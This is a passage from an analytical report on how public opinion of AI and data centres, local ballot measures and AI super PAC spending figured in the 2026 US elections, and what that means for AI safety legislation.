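CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that over half of respondents called AI data centres a major factor. This probably doesn't independently confirm NBC's figure, because both may well come from the same interviews. In 2025, the polling company SSRS ran a single poll for CBS News, NBC and four other news organizations.

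Published figures for how many people think AI harms society differ too. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do more harm than good. In October, 57% of Americans told an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The exit poll covered voters rather than all adults, but the electorate's Democratic lean can't explain the whole difference, because even among Democrats in the October poll, only 63% called AI bad for society. The wording probably matters more, since the exit poll asked about the future balance of harm and help, while the October poll asked whether AI was good or bad.

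In another NBC poll, from March, 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that 34% held the opposite view, which leaves 9% who took neither side. Excluding that 9%, the share who thought the risks were greater is 63%. Much of the apparent rise between March and November could therefore come from a change in the answer options.

### Votes on data centres

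Ballot measures avoid some of these problems because people cast real votes on a single question. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local contests on 3 November, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large developments.

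The margins were wide. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the Newsweek event Mills covers that Democratic and Republican areas barely differed in these votes.

These votes are strong evidence of what people in those towns think. They are weaker evidence of how much the issue affects people's choice of candidates, because a Republican who dislikes data centres could vote against one and still vote for every Republican on the ballot. The towns were also atypical, since many held a vote only because opponents had already organized.

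That organizing is evidence of a constituency. Barry Blankenship began leading an opposition group in Trenton after developers proposed two projects near his home, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A statewide coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen communities write their measures, and is now collecting signatures for an amendment to Ohio's constitution that would ban large data centres. These people have organized, as AI safety campaigners hope their audiences will, but local building proposals prompted them, and the residents WVXU interviewed talked about bills, noise and water.

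A Republican primary in Utah is better evidence that the subject can change a vote for a candidate. Stuart Adams, the longest-serving president of the state's senate, had championed a proposed AI campus of up to nine gigawatts near the Great Salt Lake. In June he lost to Stephanie Hollist by 43% to 34%. Voters in the primary couldn't punish President Trump's party by choosing a Democrat, so the national mood can't easily explain the result. But again, residents feared for their water and electricity supply.

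### What the super PAC records show

Both AI super PAC networks claimed success. Public First, which backs stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, the industry's network, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit reported that 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still uncalled. On win rates alone, Leading the Future did much better, 85% to 59%.

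However, many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of them had a 98% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had a 25% chance. Leading the Future could then expect 41 wins even if its advertisements changed nobody's vote. Public First could likewise expect its ten wins from 17 candidates with a 60% chance each. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal spending records and found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

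A winner may not agree with the network that backed him. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal "guardrails". Donors may still gain access to these politicians, which is most useful to a group that wants to stop or weaken a bill. To learn whether the ads won votes, an evaluator would need to compare the candidates with similar ones whom neither network backed, or persuade a network to choose at random which districts saw its ads.

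The networks' largest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, but he still lost. As Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is therefore little evidence that voters rejected regulation.

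Defeating one legislator can still frighten others, which is probably why an industry would spend so much on a single primary. The industry's network won this one, but the race also mobilized safety advocates, and two of the network's prominent donors later pulled back.

Leading the Future then spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Groups linked to it spent heavily on only one competitive race, putting $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years before. Sledge quotes observers who think the network retreated because AI money had become an embarrassment to candidates. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives another reason, which is that the network thought money did more in primaries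 to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

Two politicians who wrote state AI laws won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, won after the network gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. His home city of San Francisco is so Democratic that his victory is weak evidence about voters elsewhere. Manny Rutinel of Colorado made his record on AI regulation central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). He won a swing district, which suggests that supporting AI rules is at least not a handicap in a close race, though Democrats won seats like his across the country.

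Wiener's and Rutinel's knowledge may matter more than the evidence their victories provide about voters, because each has already taken an AI bill through a legislature against industry opposition.

### What turned voters against AI

Whether AI safety outreach deserves credit for any of this depends on why voters were angry. Survey researchers writing in The Conversation polled 1,000 American adults in August 2026 and found that 65% opposed building data centres in their community. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale use.

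If everyone in that 13% opposed data centres, they made up a fifth of the opponents. Safety outreach can account for at most part of that fifth, since people distrust the industry for many reasons. This count leaves out people who gave a local reason but were also uneasy about AI. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were also more opposed to a nearby data centre, but that doesn't show which attitude came first.

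Polling trends support the same conclusion. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg center polls in which opposition to data centres rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer. Views of AI in general were already poor and show no comparable change. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* reports that only 37% of voters called AI good for society in November 2025, and 42% of adults said so in the October 2026 poll. These are different polls, so the figures don't show that AI became more popular. But if videos and books about AI risk had caused the rise in opposition to data centres, opinion of AI should have worsened at least as fast as opinion of data centres.

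The main popular works of 2025, including the *AI 2027* video and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out before the first of those polls. They could have changed minds by then, and no poll cited here repeats a question asked before their release. An evaluator can therefore rule out only a large new effect of outreach during 2026.

Other causes of voters' concern about AI have better evidence behind them than safety outreach does. In the October poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared for the careers they were just starting. In April, 56% of voters said AI hurt job creation and 21% said it helped, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. People didn't need safety outreach to hear about job losses, because AI executives were already predicting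 them in public.

Hacking worried even more people. In October, after a year in which AI-enabled attacks were often in the news, 73% saw a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems. The NBC poll in which 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits had finished by 3 March, months before the summer's incidents, so those incidents may have deepened people's worry but can't have started it.

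Party strategy probably made data centres matter more to voters who were already annoyed. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, Democrats united around the issue about a year before the election. Fortune (2025) describes it as already resonating in state elections that November. Trump kept defending data centres, which made it harder for Republican candidates to disown them. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. That is consistent with the issue winning votes for Democrats, but people may also adopt the views of a party they have already chosen.

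The economy is an even simpler explanation for the Democrats' victory. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump", and Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting". Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, lost even after turning against data centres and saying the state would stop issuing permits. His opponent said the pause was one in name only, so voters may not have believed Abbott. Still, it is hard to argue that data centres decided a race in which both candidates claimed to be on the same side.

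Fear of extinction is common, though it ranks below the other worries. One in three Americans in the October poll saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned the danger in his victory speech when he described technology executives who build bunkers while warning about their own products. Safety outreach may have helped make it normal for a senator to say this, but Ossoff attributed the warning to the executives.

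Outreach might be worthwhile even if it deserves only a small share of the credit. In the earlier example, outreach matched the fellowship if it added about 11,600 people who would vote on AI regulation. The table assumes 110 million voters and, generously, that about a fifth of AI voters care about AI itself, based on the fifth of data centre opponents who distrust AI.

| Measure of salience | AI voters | Those who distrust AI itself | Share that outreach must have produced |
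|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for the vote (1%) | 1.1 million | 220,000 | 1 in 19 |
| "Crucial" to the vote (23%) | 25 million | 5.1 million | 1 in 436 |

The second row undermines the assumption behind the target, even though it makes the target look easy to reach. The example assumed that every 100,000 such voters raise a law's chances by one percentage point. At that rate, 5.1 million would raise them by 51 points, and nothing since the election suggests that a strict AI law has become nearly that much more likely. If there are millions of these voters, each new one adds much less than the example assumed. Each could matter more if there are only 220,000, but then outreach would have to have produced one in nineteen of them. In both cases, a convinced viewer who would have voted for the same candidate anyway adds nothing to that candidate's total.

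A Dutch case shows that people will vote against a data centre without any fear of AI. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a small town, approved a very large data centre for Meta. A local party that opposed the project came first in the council elections the following March, and Meta suspended its plans within weeks, though national politicians had also turned against the project and the government had paused permits for the largest sites. This was months before the release of ChatGPT, and the arguments were about farmland and electricity.

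### Whether opinion becomes law

Political scientists disagree about how much American laws follow what most people want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the views of people at different income levels and of organized interest groups. After accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, they found that the average citizen's views had almost no effect on whether a change was adopted. Changes that four in five affluent people favored were adopted about 45% of the time, compared with 18% for changes that one in five favored. Average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so ordinary voters often get the policies they want, but this happens much less often when the two groups disagree.

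Paul Burstein reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), a review of earlier research. Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases tested. The effect was larger on subjects the public cared about, and it remained when researchers took interest groups into account. His results and those of Gilens and Page conflict less than they seem to, because Gilens and Page averaged over a large number of proposals, including many that few voters would have followed. Burstein's review implies that opinion should matter least on those.

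Affluent voters view AI more favorably than voters overall. In the Fox News poll of April 2026, 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favorable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. People who view AI favorably can still support regulating it, and organized groups are spending money on both sides. Even so, Gilens and Page's results give some reason to expect that Congress will discount the public's dislike of AI. Burstein's results suggest that Congress will respond first on the issues voters care about most, which at present means electricity bills.

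Congress has so far behaved roughly as Burstein's results would suggest. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill to protect households from the cost of powering data centres. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to advance, Democrats blocked it by 57 to 43. Senators then wrote a stronger version, under which any new data centre that draws at least 20 megawatts would have to cover everything it adds to the cost of generating and delivering electricity. The Senate's first vote on that version, scheduled for 9 November, was on whether to open debate.

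The new version also shows how a popular demand can change in Congress. The same bill would set deadlines for federal environmental reviews and give opponents 150 days to sue over a federal permit, down from six years for most challenges now. A coalition of 185 environmental, labor and community groups called the bill a back-door deal for data centres. Neither version deals with how companies test or train AI models.

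Laws on dangerous AI systems face the same 60-vote rule. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, cited the rule as a reason for advocates to seek a broad coalition. Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the election, so they would have had to gain 13 to pass such a law alone. Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", could also veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. NBC projected 258 Democratic seats, so at least 32 Republicans would have to join them.

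The 60-vote rule also protects existing regulation. Leading the Future wants a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws, and an ordinary bill to do that would need 60 Senate votes too. Voters who can't persuade 60 senators to pass a safety law might still persuade 41 to block that bill. The rule doesn't apply to certain budget bills, which need only a simple majority.

Public support is therefore more likely to have an effect in the states. Democrats will control at least 50 of the country's 99 state legislative chambers, their first majority of chambers since before the 2010 elections. Texas and Georgia also elected governors who had promised to halt new data centres. A state law on advanced AI can apply to companies based elsewhere if they do business in the state, so one large state can influence practice nationally. But controlling a chamber doesn't mean its members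 will spend time on AI safety, and most of the promises candidates made this year were about electricity, water and jobs.

### If AI becomes a Democratic issue

Until recently, neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In NBC's March poll, 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at handling it and 19% chose Democrats. A Republican pollster who worked on the survey called the issue "up for grabs". By October, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Democrats were already more negative about AI in the March poll.

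Safety advocates risk Republican opposition if Republicans come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause. Democrats have an incentive to make the issue partisan, since attacking technology billionaires has just worked for them. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would "need to plant new forests". If such attacks lead Republican senators to defend the industry, a law that needs 60 votes becomes less likely, even with strong Democratic support.

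Some evidence counts against this fear. In the August survey, 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their own communities, and the exit polls also found most Republicans opposed. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, which found that both parties' comments on data centres turned negative and that Republicans' comments were more negative than Democrats'. Public First also has a separate arm for each party. One of the Republicans it supported, Celeste Maloy of Utah, has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

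Abbott's defeat could work against that trend, because a Republican might conclude that turning against data centres gains him nothing. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now leads an AI safety group, thinks Abbott might have done better by acting earlier and more firmly, but doubts he would have won. His view supports outreach to Republican audiences well before a campaign, when a politician can change position without seeming to follow his opponent.

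Some advocates might accept AI safety becoming a partisan issue if that helped pass laws in Democratic states. That makes sense if state laws are enough to control the most dangerous systems. It makes much less sense for advocates who want an international treaty, because the Senate can approve one only with the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

### If voters want different rules

Local limits on data centres don't require anyone to test a model or report an accident. They may not reduce the computing power available for training either. The Free Press Journal reports that some analysts expect projects to move to other states. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* adds that state law often protects projects that already have approval, and that existing sites may become more valuable because they face less new competition. Local bans could therefore help the companies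 that already own the most data centres.

A voter who would welcome a data centre that covered its own costs and used little water is not an ally in slowing AI down. Some safety advocates would reply that slower construction is good whatever voters' motives, because it gives researchers and governments more time. If enough places refuse data centres, developers will at least face delays and higher costs. But this argument is about the supply of computing power, not public support for slowing AI.

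Many voters have no fixed idea of which rules they want. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mamo said the voters he met weren't angry about "any one very specific thing", but felt that the world was slipping out of their control. When asked how policymakers should respond to workers' fears, he admitted there was no robust set of answers yet. New members of Congress therefore have a reason to act on AI and considerable freedom to choose how, so the people who draft the first bills they see may have a lot of influence over what they do.
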